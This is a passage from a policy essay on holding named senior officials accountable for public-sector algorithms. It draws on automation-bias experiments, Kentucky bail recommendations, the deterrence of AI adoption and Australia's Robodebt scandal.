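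Two smaller experiments are more favourable to accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, found that people who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with an AI partner. There were only 40 of them. The extra time fits the assumption that care takes effort, and an agency that names an official without allowing for the delay encourages reports made without that care.

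Recent experiments with money show how much consequences alone can change people's choices. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

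In one of these, the researchers reminded people before every question that money was at stake. Among participants who could consult the AI, which gave bad advice, this raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% and the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%. They also asked for advice less often. People who had no AI and no money at stake did much better, getting 28% right and declining 32% of the questions.

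The stakes in these experiments were tiny and nobody had to explain an answer to anyone, so they tested the effect of consequences alone. The researchers also chose an AI model that would fail, whereas a benefits score is right about many people. Still, a named official must be willing to say "I don't know", which is what TSB's chief information officer should have told his board about the supplier's readiness. In an earlier experiment in the series, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76, even though it made them less accurate. An official who feels sure about a system after reading a fluent summary of it may have the same problem.

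The experiment closest to a public body's situation does not seem to have published results. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to repeat their Dutch study of teachers' dismissals, but with some randomly chosen participants knowing before they decided that they were accountable. They wanted to see whether this stopped people from following a score more readily when it matched a stereotype. Accountability could plausibly work either way, since someone who expects to justify a decision might examine the evidence more fairly, or might rely on the score because it is easier to cite than a hunch.

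The literature on automation bias is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) fairly summarises it in stating that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

None of these experiments tested senior leaders deciding whether a whole organisation should adopt a system. The participants were mostly students, members of the public and pilots, and they made quick decisions about single events. A director has months rather than seconds to decide, can ask specialists to study the question, has more to lose than a student, and has had years of practice at explaining decisions afterwards. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

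### Who asks, and what they ask about

Accountability can also make judgement worse. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) proposed a framework for predicting when it reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it does harm. In a 1999 review, they concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience must also be well informed, want an accurate answer, have a legitimate reason to ask and care more about how people reached a judgement than about which judgement they reached.

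A benefits director could easily face the opposite conditions. If the minister has already announced the savings, the director knows what the minister wants to hear. If the agency names the director after signing the contract, the director will be defending a decision the agency has already made. It would be better for the director to answer to an auditor with no stake in the system than to the minister, and the agency should name the director before it chooses a supplier.

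Some evidence suggests that people at work tailor their judgement to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* recruited account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes encouraged these professionals to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. An official doing the same with the benefits score would truthfully tell the minister that the tool is 95% accurate, but leave out the less welcome fact that six in seven of the people it flags are innocent.

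A forum can ask about the process, meaning how the official made the decision, or about the outcome. Psychologists used to favour process accountability quite firmly. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) review the experiments behind that preference and point to blind spots in them. They note that managers in the public and private sectors repeatedly have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

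The benefits of process accountability seem to depend on the task. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), it consistently improved judgement when people could weigh each clue separately. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others. A caseworker checking whether a month's wages appear twice has a simple task in this sense, but a director deciding whether a score is fit to use has a complex one, because the harm from a given error rate depends on the threshold, the caseworkers' time and how quickly the agency withholds money. If the results apply outside the laboratory, process accountability would help the caseworker more than the director.

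According to *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters in a tournament who answered for their accuracy outperformed those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But accountability for methods encouraged forecasters to share knowledge that made others more accurate. Those who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their methods, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their accuracy.

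Forecasters have an advantage over senior officials because they make many predictions and soon find out which were wrong, while a director might launch only two or three systems in a career. In the model, 80% of officials who skip the study have no serious failure, and 5% of those who do the study still have one. A forum that looked only at whether a launch had failed would therefore clear most of the careless officials and punish some of the careful ones.

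However, a benefits score produces thousands of smaller outcomes every year. The forum could ask how many of the people the score flagged turned out to be innocent, whether that number was falling, and what the official did about it. This would give the official feedback similar to a forecaster's, and no one would have to wait for a scandal to learn from the results.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

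An official who expects some of the blame to fall on someone or something else fears a smaller penalty. Suppose the penalty for a failed launch is 40, but the official expects the supplier to take 60% of the blame, leaving a penalty of 16. The official then expects to lose 3.2 by launching without a study and 3.8 by studying first, and so skips the study. The question is whether people behave as though blame can be shifted to algorithms in the same way.

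The best evidence comes from Kentucky's bail courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. A court employee scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using a checklist, mostly about criminal history, then phoned a judge. The employee could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the score. Within minutes, the judge decided whether to demand money for release or grant "lenient bail", which required none.

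In June 2011 a new state law recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It did not change how court staff calculated risk, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. About 90% of cases fell into the two lower groups, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases, so the legislature was clearly asking them to release more people.

Albright compares defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants who scored 13 posed almost the same risk as those who scored 14, but after the law took effect in June 2011, only a score of 13 came with a recommendation for lenient bail. Before the law, defendants just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase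 is the estimated effect of the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, this was an increase of about 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the change might have come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time. Albright estimated how common this was from the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining cases leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%. An earlier draft put the effect at 50%, which is the figure McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*.

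Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see that such a person is low risk without a checklist, yet the share of these cases given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

If the recommendations had merely informed judges about risk, they should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk. Albright therefore suggests that they changed what a mistake would cost the judge. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake. When a judge jails someone who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody can. In Albright's model, a judge demands money when

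(chance of misconduct if released × blame for that misconduct) > (chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the left side is 0.2 × 30 = 6 and the right side is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Since 6 is greater than 5, the judge demands money. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame from 30 to 20, the left side falls to 4 and the judge grants lenient bail, although the defendant is no less dangerous.

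Albright calls this a reduction in liability, but in the model judges risk damage to their reputations, not a legal penalty. This explanation is also an inference, because Albright did not ask the judges why they changed their decisions, and there are other possible reasons. Some may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, while others may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what other judges considered normal. Judges also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do. The study is convincing that a recommendation can change decisions without adding any information about risk, but less convincing about why.

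The anecdotes Albright collected do favour blame as an explanation. Judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist, asked about ignoring a high-risk warning, said, "you're just going to let them go?" Removing a recommendation may also affect decisions. Albright cites David Hausman's study of the American immigration authorities, whose release rate fell by half after their software stopped recommending release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the missing recommendation caused.

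In Kentucky, elected politicians provided the cover from blame. The algorithm was a checklist whose scores did not imply that 13 points should mean release. The legislature chose that threshold, and as Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". A named senior official would be in a similar position. If a benefits director approves the threshold and everybody knows that the director answers for it, a caseworker who stops a payment on the system's advice can shift blame to the director.

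Naming a senior person could make junior staff follow the score more closely, because doing so would become safer for them. This would improve decisions if the score is good, since judges who depart from good recommendations often do worse. But if the score counts some people's wages twice, following it more closely would spread the error further. The named official's rules for caseworkers should therefore protect those who overrule the system for a stated reason at least as well as those who follow it.

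### Whether the public accepts the excuse

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the American public would give judges the protection from blame that they may expect when using an algorithm. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison, and the judge had agreed or disagreed. Participants then rated how much each party was to blame.

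In the first study, which used two samples totaling 2,765 people, blame for a judge who followed the algorithm was higher than for a judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the full scale. The researchers had predicted it would be lower. For a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice, blame was higher by about 6% of the scale. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a probation officer.

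Participants blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. The effects were small, and participants were no less likely to vote for the judge.

A second study, with 1,423 people, found no significant difference in blame between a judge who decided alone and one who followed or rejected an algorithm. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, rather than that it increased blame. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, though, participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least.

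The second study also suggests why following an algorithm's advice may not work as an excuse. Some participants thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, and they blamed the judge more. One comment was that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues caution that this part of their analysis is not very robust, but it is consistent with how little sympathy ministers usually get when they blame a computer.

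*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) reports that citizens hold public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. However, citizens assigned more responsibility when the body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Officials might therefore avoid some blame by buying a system, so a rule that names an official should state that the duty is the same for bought systems.

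Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, ran an experiment with real money in which participants could punish people who had behaved selfishly. Participants were more lenient when the selfish person had been advised to be selfish, and harsher when the person had been advised to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human did not affect the punishment, although participants considered people who followed selfish AI advice more responsible than those who followed selfish human advice.

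So bad advice excused the selfish participants in that experiment but not the judge. This may be partly because the judge's mistake killed someone, while the participants had cost somebody a little money, and partly because the participants held no office. People expect a judge to weigh advice, and they presumably expect the same of a senior official.

Officials may still believe that following a tool's recommendation would protect them from public blame when it would not. Serious failures are rare, so most officials never find out how the public would react. They are more used to internal forums, which may well be lenient towards somebody who followed an approved tool. A disciplinary panel that asks whether an official took reasonable steps will count the tool's recommendation in the official's favour, while a newspaper reader sees only a dead pedestrian or an evicted family.

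Kentucky's judges may not have been wrong. State law backed the recommendation they received, while the one in Ozer and colleagues' story came from computer scientists and criminal justice experts. Voters might excuse a judge for following the legislature but not for following software. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that the legislature had issued the recommendation and others that a company had.

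Some managers already seem doubtful about using algorithms to shield themselves from blame. Leib and colleagues cite research by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisers to algorithms. Of the participants, these managers most resemble named officials, but they were choosing an adviser, so the result does not show whether accountability would have made them more careful.

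### Managers' conduct in finance

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the British finance regime, a large majority of industry respondents thought the regime had improved behaviour. The regime should offer better evidence because it applies to real senior managers, but the evaluation relied heavily on what people in the industry reported in surveys and interviews.

The survey result is mildly encouraging, but the people who answered knew what their regulator hoped to hear, and managers who have spent a year documenting their responsibilities are likely to believe the work was worthwhile. Pilots who felt accountable did check more, so a manager's report of feeling more accountable may be a good sign, but the researchers could not produce the same improvement by imposing accountability. The survey also cannot separate the regime's effects from those of other changes in banking after the 2008 crisis,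 including stricter rules on capital and bonuses.

The small number of fines could mean that the threat of a fine works, or that managers have learned the threat is weak. In the model, an official who studies every system and one who never expects to face a forum could both go a whole career without a penalty.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing complaints and rule breaches at firms already covered by the regime with those at firms not yet covered. The regime reached banks in 2016, insurers at the end of 2018 and most other financial firms a year later, though the pandemic would distort the last part of the comparison. A government with a hundred scoring systems could run a cleaner test by naming a senior official for fifty randomly chosen systems a year before the others, then counting how many innocent people each group of systems flagged.

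## Whether named accountability deters adoption

An official who expects a heavy enough penalty for failure will refuse to launch even a well-studied system. Some of Copeland's readers predicted that public bodies would react this way. The argument for that prediction is that few people notice when a public body does nothing.

Suppose the benefits agency could buy a tool that corrects payments automatically. Each year it would raise payments by an average of £300 for 20,000 people who receive too little, and wrongly cut payments to 200 others. The 200 would notice at once, and some would complain to their MPs or to a newspaper. If the named official rejected the tool, the 20,000 would go without a total of £6 million a year, but few would learn that a tool could have helped. Rejecting the tool is therefore safer for the official, who would have to answer for the wrongful cuts if it were adopted.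 Bail judges face the same imbalance, because nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released.

The opposite argument is that projects stall because nobody is clearly in charge of them. BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a consultancy report drawing on about 20 interviews across ten countries, describes a team whose AI assistant sorted enquiries and helped staff draft replies. The prototype worked well, but the team then needed overlapping privacy, legal, procurement and executive approvals, and nobody could show it who had authority to make the final decision. An Australian official told BCG of 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or nearly the same information. Naming someone who can approve a project should help when reviewers can only refuse it.

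BCG also found that naming a very senior AI official only added a layer of reporting when agencies had not settled what that person could decide. BCG advises governments and wants them to adopt AI faster, and its interviews cannot establish how often projects stall or whether naming an owner restarts them. But the accounts are specific enough to make it credible that some projects stall because they have no named owner.

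The two arguments imply that agencies will drop different systems. If officials mainly fear blame, they will drop systems whose mistakes have identifiable victims, however large the benefits, and keep those whose mistakes are hard to trace. For example, they would drop the payment-correcting tool but keep an assistant that summarises meetings. If unclear ownership is the main problem, agencies that name a decision-maker will finish more of their pilots and will mostly drop systems that no senior person was willing to defend.

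Dropping a system can also be the intended result, since Copeland wanted leaders to deploy only what they sufficiently understood. Suppose an agency has 20 proposals, six of which would do more harm than good, and officials drop five because a named official would have to answer for the results. If those five are all harmful, the rule has stopped all but one of the harmful systems. If they all come from the other 14, the public loses five useful services and still gets the six harmful ones. The agency launches 15 systems in both cases, so counting launches would not show which had happened.

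### What public bodies report

The fullest British figures come from the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government*. Auditors surveyed 89 government bodies in autumn 2023, and 87 replied. Each said whether it agreed that various factors were barriers to using AI. The last column below gives the likely effect of naming an official, which the survey did not cover.

| Barrier | Bodies that agreed | Likely effect of naming an official |
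|---|---|---|
| Recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills | 70% | None directly |
| Lack of funding | 70% | None directly |
| Unclear legal liability | 67% | Could reduce the confusion or add to the worry |
| Missing or poor data | 62% | None directly |
| Risk of inaccurate outputs | 57% | Gives one person a reason to worry about them |
| Lack of guidance | 49% | Gives staff someone to ask |
| Lack of demand from senior leaders | 15% | Could reduce demand, if leaders fear blame |

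Shortages of people, money and data would hold a project back regardless of who was accountable for it. Fear of blame should mainly make senior leaders reluctant, but 61% of the bodies disagreed that a lack of senior demand was a barrier, which is some evidence against the deterrence argument. However, the list of barriers did not include personal blame, and an organisation is unlikely to tell its auditor in a formal reply that its leaders are afraid.

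The 67% figure for legal liability includes bodies that did not understand the law as well as any that feared being sued, and it concerns legal consequences rather than difficult questioning by a committee. 70% of bodies said that central help with legal considerations was very important. They may have wanted clarity about who was responsible, which a rule on named officials would partly provide.

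Of the 32 bodies that had already deployed AI, 24 said their systems always or usually had a named, accountable owner. Naming an owner therefore does not prevent deployment. It could still discourage some bodies from deploying AI, because the 32 exclude any body whose owner was too nervous to proceed. The figure also does not include how senior the owners were.

Later evidence points mostly to the same shortages. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, found that 21 of the 72 highest-risk old computer systems still had no repair funding, as The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* reported in March 2025. Beyond the Vote (2026) records that the government postponed its deadline for tracking that funding from January to autumn 2026. In the United States, 44% of federal agency leaders called the skills gap the top barrier to their modernisation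 goals, according to HRTech Cube's *EY Survey Highlights Workforce Skills as Barrier to Efficiency*.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises interviews that Yigitcanlar, Agdas and Degirmenci held with city managers in Australia and the United States. The managers mentioned concerns about accountability as a constraint, along with funding, expertise, biased data, legal uncertainty and resistance from users. A list like this does not show how much each constraint matters. Concern about accountability also may not mean fear for one's own career, since a manager may doubt that anyone could explain the system to residents.

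Fear of penalties and a shortage of analysts also make each other worse. In the earlier model, if the agency had so few analysts that a proper study cost the official 12 instead of 3, no penalty would make the official do one. The official would launch without a study if the expected penalty was below 50 and refuse to launch if it was above 50. An agency that names an official but gives them nobody to test the system should therefore expect more refusals, and hiring two analysts would remove some of what looks like timidity.

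Senior officials talk as though fear of blame matters. *DWP boss* (Trendall, 2025) reports that Sir Peter Schofield, who runs the Department for Work and Pensions, told the Public Accounts Committee that innovation requires those who scrutinise government to forgive mistakes. The head of the National Audit Office said in a speech, reported by David Hencke, that officials no longer had reason to fear that MPs would leave them to take the blame, because the committee had become more critical of those who stuck to safe procedures. Both could be right, since officials may go on fearing the committee long after it has changed. But Schofield regularly has to answer to the committee, so he has an interest in its forgiveness.

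### Adoption where officials are named

No published study appears to isolate how naming an official affects adoption. Comparing adoption before and after Australia, Canada or the United States introduced its rules would not settle the question, because AI improved so much over the same years. The comparison would also be premature in Australia, where agencies have until December 2026 to appoint owners for individual systems.

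The available figures rule out a collapse in AI adoption. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports a survey of 30 departments, apparently carried out by a public relations firm, in which the share using AI rose from 81% to 100% in a year. Gallup found that AI use in American public-sector workplaces stayed much closer to private-sector levels than the scarcity of AI specialists would suggest, especially in 2025, the year the White House told agencies to keep or appoint chief AI officers. These figures don't show whether adoption would have been faster or slower without named officials. Gallup also measured what employees use, which can differ greatly from what their employers have approved.

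Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, compared workers' own use of generative AI with their reports of whether their organisation had adopted AI, using a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers. In the EU countries covered, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The figures were 55% and 36% in Britain, and 70% and 32% in the United States. More than half of all respondents said there was not enough guidance. The researchers warned that their respondents, recruited through an online panel, may be keener on technology than their colleagues, so the true levels of use are probably lower.

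This gap may exist because staff can open ChatGPT in a minute, while a department can take a year to buy software; the survey doesn't show that fear among leaders caused it. But if a director refuses to approve an AI tool, caseworkers may paste claimants' details into an unapproved one, with no impact assessment, no record of its output and no senior person to answer for it. Some of BCG's interviewees were already worried about this. A rule that deterred directors from formally adopting AI could therefore reduce accountability without much reducing AI use, so the named official should also answer for unapproved use in the service.

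Clear leadership seems to accompany confident use of AI. In Public First's *Country Factsheet UK*, 46% of public servants cited a lack of clear direction from leaders, and about two in five were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries and reports that 91% of those in countries with clear guidance and backing felt confident using AI. This fits the argument that ownership helps, but those countries may differ in many other ways, and people who feel confident using AI do not necessarily use it well.

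Canada's published impact assessments offer a better test than any of these surveys. The deputy head must approve any system that scores above 50%. If many systems score just under that mark and few just over it, the approval rule is probably changing behaviour. Researchers would then have to read the assessments to find out whether departments had made their systems safer or had only given answers that lowered the score. They would still miss projects that departments abandoned before assessing them, where deterrence would be strongest.

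### Matching duties to risk

The easiest way to limit deterrence is to require less for systems that can do little harm. In his principle 3, Copeland proposed rating algorithms from 1 to 5 by their possible impact on an individual, so that auditors could concentrate on the most dangerous. He did not settle who would assign the ratings.

Vague categories cause much of the delay that BCG describes. Reviewers who are unsure what AI can do tend to treat generative AI as high risk by default, and one official complained of "exquisitely governing very basic, low-risk AI use cases". New South Wales replaced a risk assessment that could take around 40 hours with a short questionnaire that gives a first answer in under 30 minutes. In Japan, ministries can go ahead with low-risk uses after documenting them internally and giving notice, and send high-risk ones to a central reviewer.

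The drawback is that nobody senior looks closely at a system in the lowest category, and some systems will be there by mistake. An assistant that drafts letters could give thousands of people the wrong deadline for an appeal, even though it sounds harmless. A senior official could answer for the classification, even when someone junior owns the system. That would take a few minutes per system and remove much of the temptation to call everything low risk.

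### Protecting officials who followed a sound process

South Korea has amended its AI law to protect officials who buy or use AI. Under the amendments, these officials need not compensate their institutions for resulting losses unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. The amendments take effect on 21 July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). Digital Today reports that they also require state institutions to give AI products priority consideration when making purchases for their work. The government evidently believes that fear of liability discourages officials from adopting AI, but its belief is weaker evidence than a measurement of that effect would be.

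This exemption weakens accountability only slightly, because it removes one financial consequence but a forum can still ask the official to explain. It would also do little to reassure an official who fears a parliamentary hearing more than having to pay.

Other Korean protections weaken accountability more. Asia Business Daily's *Immunity for Active Administration* explains that officials who follow the recommendations of a special committee in their agency are presumed immune, even when the national audit board investigates. For new technologies, the audit board will not hold officials accountable if they followed "standard procedures", according to Asia Business Daily's *Changing BAI*. But someone has to write those procedures before anyone knows how the technology will fail. If the procedures included no check for duplicated wages, an official who never thought of one would be protected,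 and nobody would be held accountable for the rent money lost by the woman whose payment stopped.

Public institutions in Korea can also ask the audit board for its opinion before acting, and they gain immunity if they follow it. The law firm Hwawoo reports that the scheme covered 83 bodies in 2018 and 651 by 2022. An auditor's opinion is worth more than a consultant's, but an auditor who has approved a plan is in a weak position to criticise it later.

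It is unclear whether such protections make officials bolder. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Office of Education Shows Low Utilization of "Active Administration Immunity System"* reports a civic group's finding that officials at one Korean education office had hardly used its immunity scheme since 2020. The officials may not have trusted the scheme, or may not have been very afraid in the first place.

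Some protection is still justified, because even a careful official will sometimes launch a system that fails. Jeremy Colman, then of the National Audit Office, said that support for risk-taking "must apply to cases where things have subsequently gone wrong", as quoted in Insurance Age's *The National Audit Office*. The best form of protection would spare officials punishment but still require them to answer questions. To qualify, they should have to show what they knew about the system's error rates and why they thought those rates acceptable, since a completed checklist proves much less.

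### Time-limited trials

A trial limits the harm from a failure, so the official has less to fear. In the earlier fraud example, trying the tool and the rushed review on 2,000 claimants instead of all 100,000 would stop payments to about 69 innocent people instead of 3,465. If the agency ran the tool alongside its existing process without acting on the flags, the trial would stop no payments, but the agency would learn less about how caseworkers respond to flags.

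BCG recommends starting with a small pilot, followed by limited use with monitoring and then a wider launch, and reassessing the system whenever it changes materially. This suits a nervous official, who can approve one stage without vouching for the later ones.

Pilots tend to go on too long, which weakens accountability. An agency can call a system a trial for years, and the named official can answer every complaint by saying that it is only a trial. The people in it are real claimants, and 69 of them would lose money under a tool that the agency already suspected might be wrong. A trial should therefore have a date on which the system switches off unless the official signs a decision to continue, and the agency should immediately repay anyone it harms.

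Departments also need to learn from each other's trials. Sanchez-Graells reports in *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons* that the Public Accounts Committee found the British government had no systematic way of bringing together lessons from pilots, including failed ones. If the first department to try a tool doesn't share its failure, the official in the next department takes the same risk without knowing it.

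### Compensation insurance

Under Copeland's principle 9, public bodies would join a dedicated insurance scheme before using algorithmic decisions in high-risk areas. The scheme would compensate people harmed by an algorithm's mistaken decision. Nesta published the idea in two sentences, which leave open the premiums, what counts as a mistake, and how to treat cases in which a caseworker made the final decision.

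Insurance could be better than accountability for the woman whose payment stopped, because she needs money for rent more than a hearing. It would help the named official less, because it protects the agency's budget, while the official is more likely to worry about bad press or a stalled career. Prompt compensation might make bad press less likely.

The premium determines how much care the scheme encourages. If the scheme pays £400 to each innocent person whose payment stops, the careful review from the fraud example leads to 495 payouts, totalling £198,000. The rushed review leads to 3,465, totalling about £1.39 million. The careful review takes roughly 1,440 more hours and would cost about £43,000 more at £30 an hour. That spending would save the agency nearly £1.2 million in premiums if its premium matched its own claims, but nothing if every agency paid the same premium.

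The savings would be that large only if everyone who is harmed made a claim. If fewer than about one in 28 did, the careful review would cost more than it saved. People who depend on benefits may not have the time or confidence to claim, so the scheme should pay automatically whenever the agency finds that it stopped a payment by mistake.

Insurance that settles claims privately would also let a faulty system run for years without anyone having to explain it. Publishing the number and cost of claims for each system, with the name of the official accountable for it, would prevent this and give auditors figures that agencies would find hard to distort. It would also restore some of the exposure that insurance was meant to relieve, but that seems an acceptable trade-off.

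### Answering for tools left unused

The most direct remedy for the imbalance is to hold officials accountable for rejecting useful tools. British institutions have moved slightly in this direction. The law firm Burges Salmon notes a recommendation that the Cabinet Office consider having each organisation describe its progress on digital and AI transformation in its annual report.

Reports of progress create a bad incentive if readers only count projects. In the earlier model, when the penalty for failure is 160, studying the system and then launching it is worth −1 to the official, so even a small penalty for refusing would persuade a careful official to go ahead. But a penalty of 25 for refusing would also persuade an official who could learn nothing about the system to launch it blind, because that is worth −22. Pressure to adopt also gives officials an excuse after a failure, since they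 can say the minister demanded progress.

Asking about particular tools that have already worked elsewhere would be safer. Suppose a neighbouring agency had run the payment-correcting tool for a year and published how many payments it raised and how many it wrongly cut. A committee could then ask the official who turned the tool down to give reasons, just as it would ask about a launch. A good answer might be that the official's agency has much worse data than its neighbour, or that it had nobody who could test the tool. The committee could do something about the lack of testers.

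## What happened to senior officials when systems failed

Officials who reject a tool for fear of blame are guessing what would happen to them if it failed. Five well-known failures offer some evidence: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, England's exam grades in 2020, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, and a British police force's case for banning football supporters. The technology ranged from simple division to generative AI.

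### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the department asked the claimant to show that the report was correct, and demanded repayment from anyone who did not.

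Suppose a man earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. His annual earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight, so the software would wrongly calculate that he had failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights he spent on benefits.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It lost in the Federal Court in 2019 and agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion the next year.

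Compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when they had looked for other evidence and found too little. When people failed to respond, Robodebt applied it without an officer first looking for other evidence, which removed the human step most likely to show that an average was wrong.

Several people could have stopped the scheme before it began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In early 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. The version that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

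Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services and its top civil servant, signed that proposal. Ministers treated such documents as a guarantee from the secretary that the department had identified all the issues. The anti-corruption commission thought that if the minister, Scott Morrison, had asked Pratt about the law, Pratt would presumably have asked his deputy, Serena Wilson, who would have asked her staff, who by then believed that averaging was lawful. His signature therefore did not provide an independent check. The commission thought that competent outside legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme, at least until Parliament changed the law.

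A second chance came in early 2017, when the department paused the scheme and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in response to public criticism. Wilson left the 2014 advice out of one reply to the Ombudsman and gave a misleading account of it in another. That April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it.

Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme, but told it not to deliver its final report. The anti-corruption commission concluded that the department feared a leak or a freedom of information request. It thought Malisa Golightly, a senior official who has since died, had probably given the instruction, whereas the earlier Royal Commission inferred that it came from the secretary, Kathryn Campbell. The minister saw PwC's main criticisms in a presentation, but the prospect of public scrutiny still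 led somebody senior to avoid a written record, which is not the effect Copeland expected accountability to have.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was the first forum to examine the whole affair. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. The Goulburn Post reports that the commission also accused another minister, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism, and thought a third, Christian Porter, should have demanded more from his department. Voters had removed their government a year earlier, so none of them was still a minister.

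The public service then examined its own staff, and in September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two were former secretaries of Human Services, Campbell with 12 breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, with 13. Campbell had failed to ensure that the department sought legal advice in 2017, and had caused averaging to resume when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts could be wrong. Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman and had been slow to end averaging after the Solicitor-General advised on its lawfulness. A single failure could break several rules, so Leon's higher total does not mean that her conduct was worse.

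Neither secretary received a penalty, because both had left the public service. For five years they must disclose the finding, if asked, when seeking work with it. The four people who still worked in the public service faced reprimands, fines or demotions, subject to a final decision by the heads of their agencies. One person retired before the sanction took effect. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to settle whether the public service commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, could investigate former agency heads.

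De Brouwer named the two secretaries but kept the other ten anonymous, reasoning that the public needed to know its most powerful officials were accountable. He wrote that leaders could delegate work but remained accountable for it, and that "but I wasn't told" was no defence. This reasoning is close to principle 8, although he applied it years after the harm.

The last forum to consider the officials' conduct was the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) records that the commission received referrals about six people in July 2023 and announced eleven months later that it would not investigate. It later reconsidered, began work in April 2025 and published its findings on 11 March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services, and that Wilson had done so by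 misleading the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

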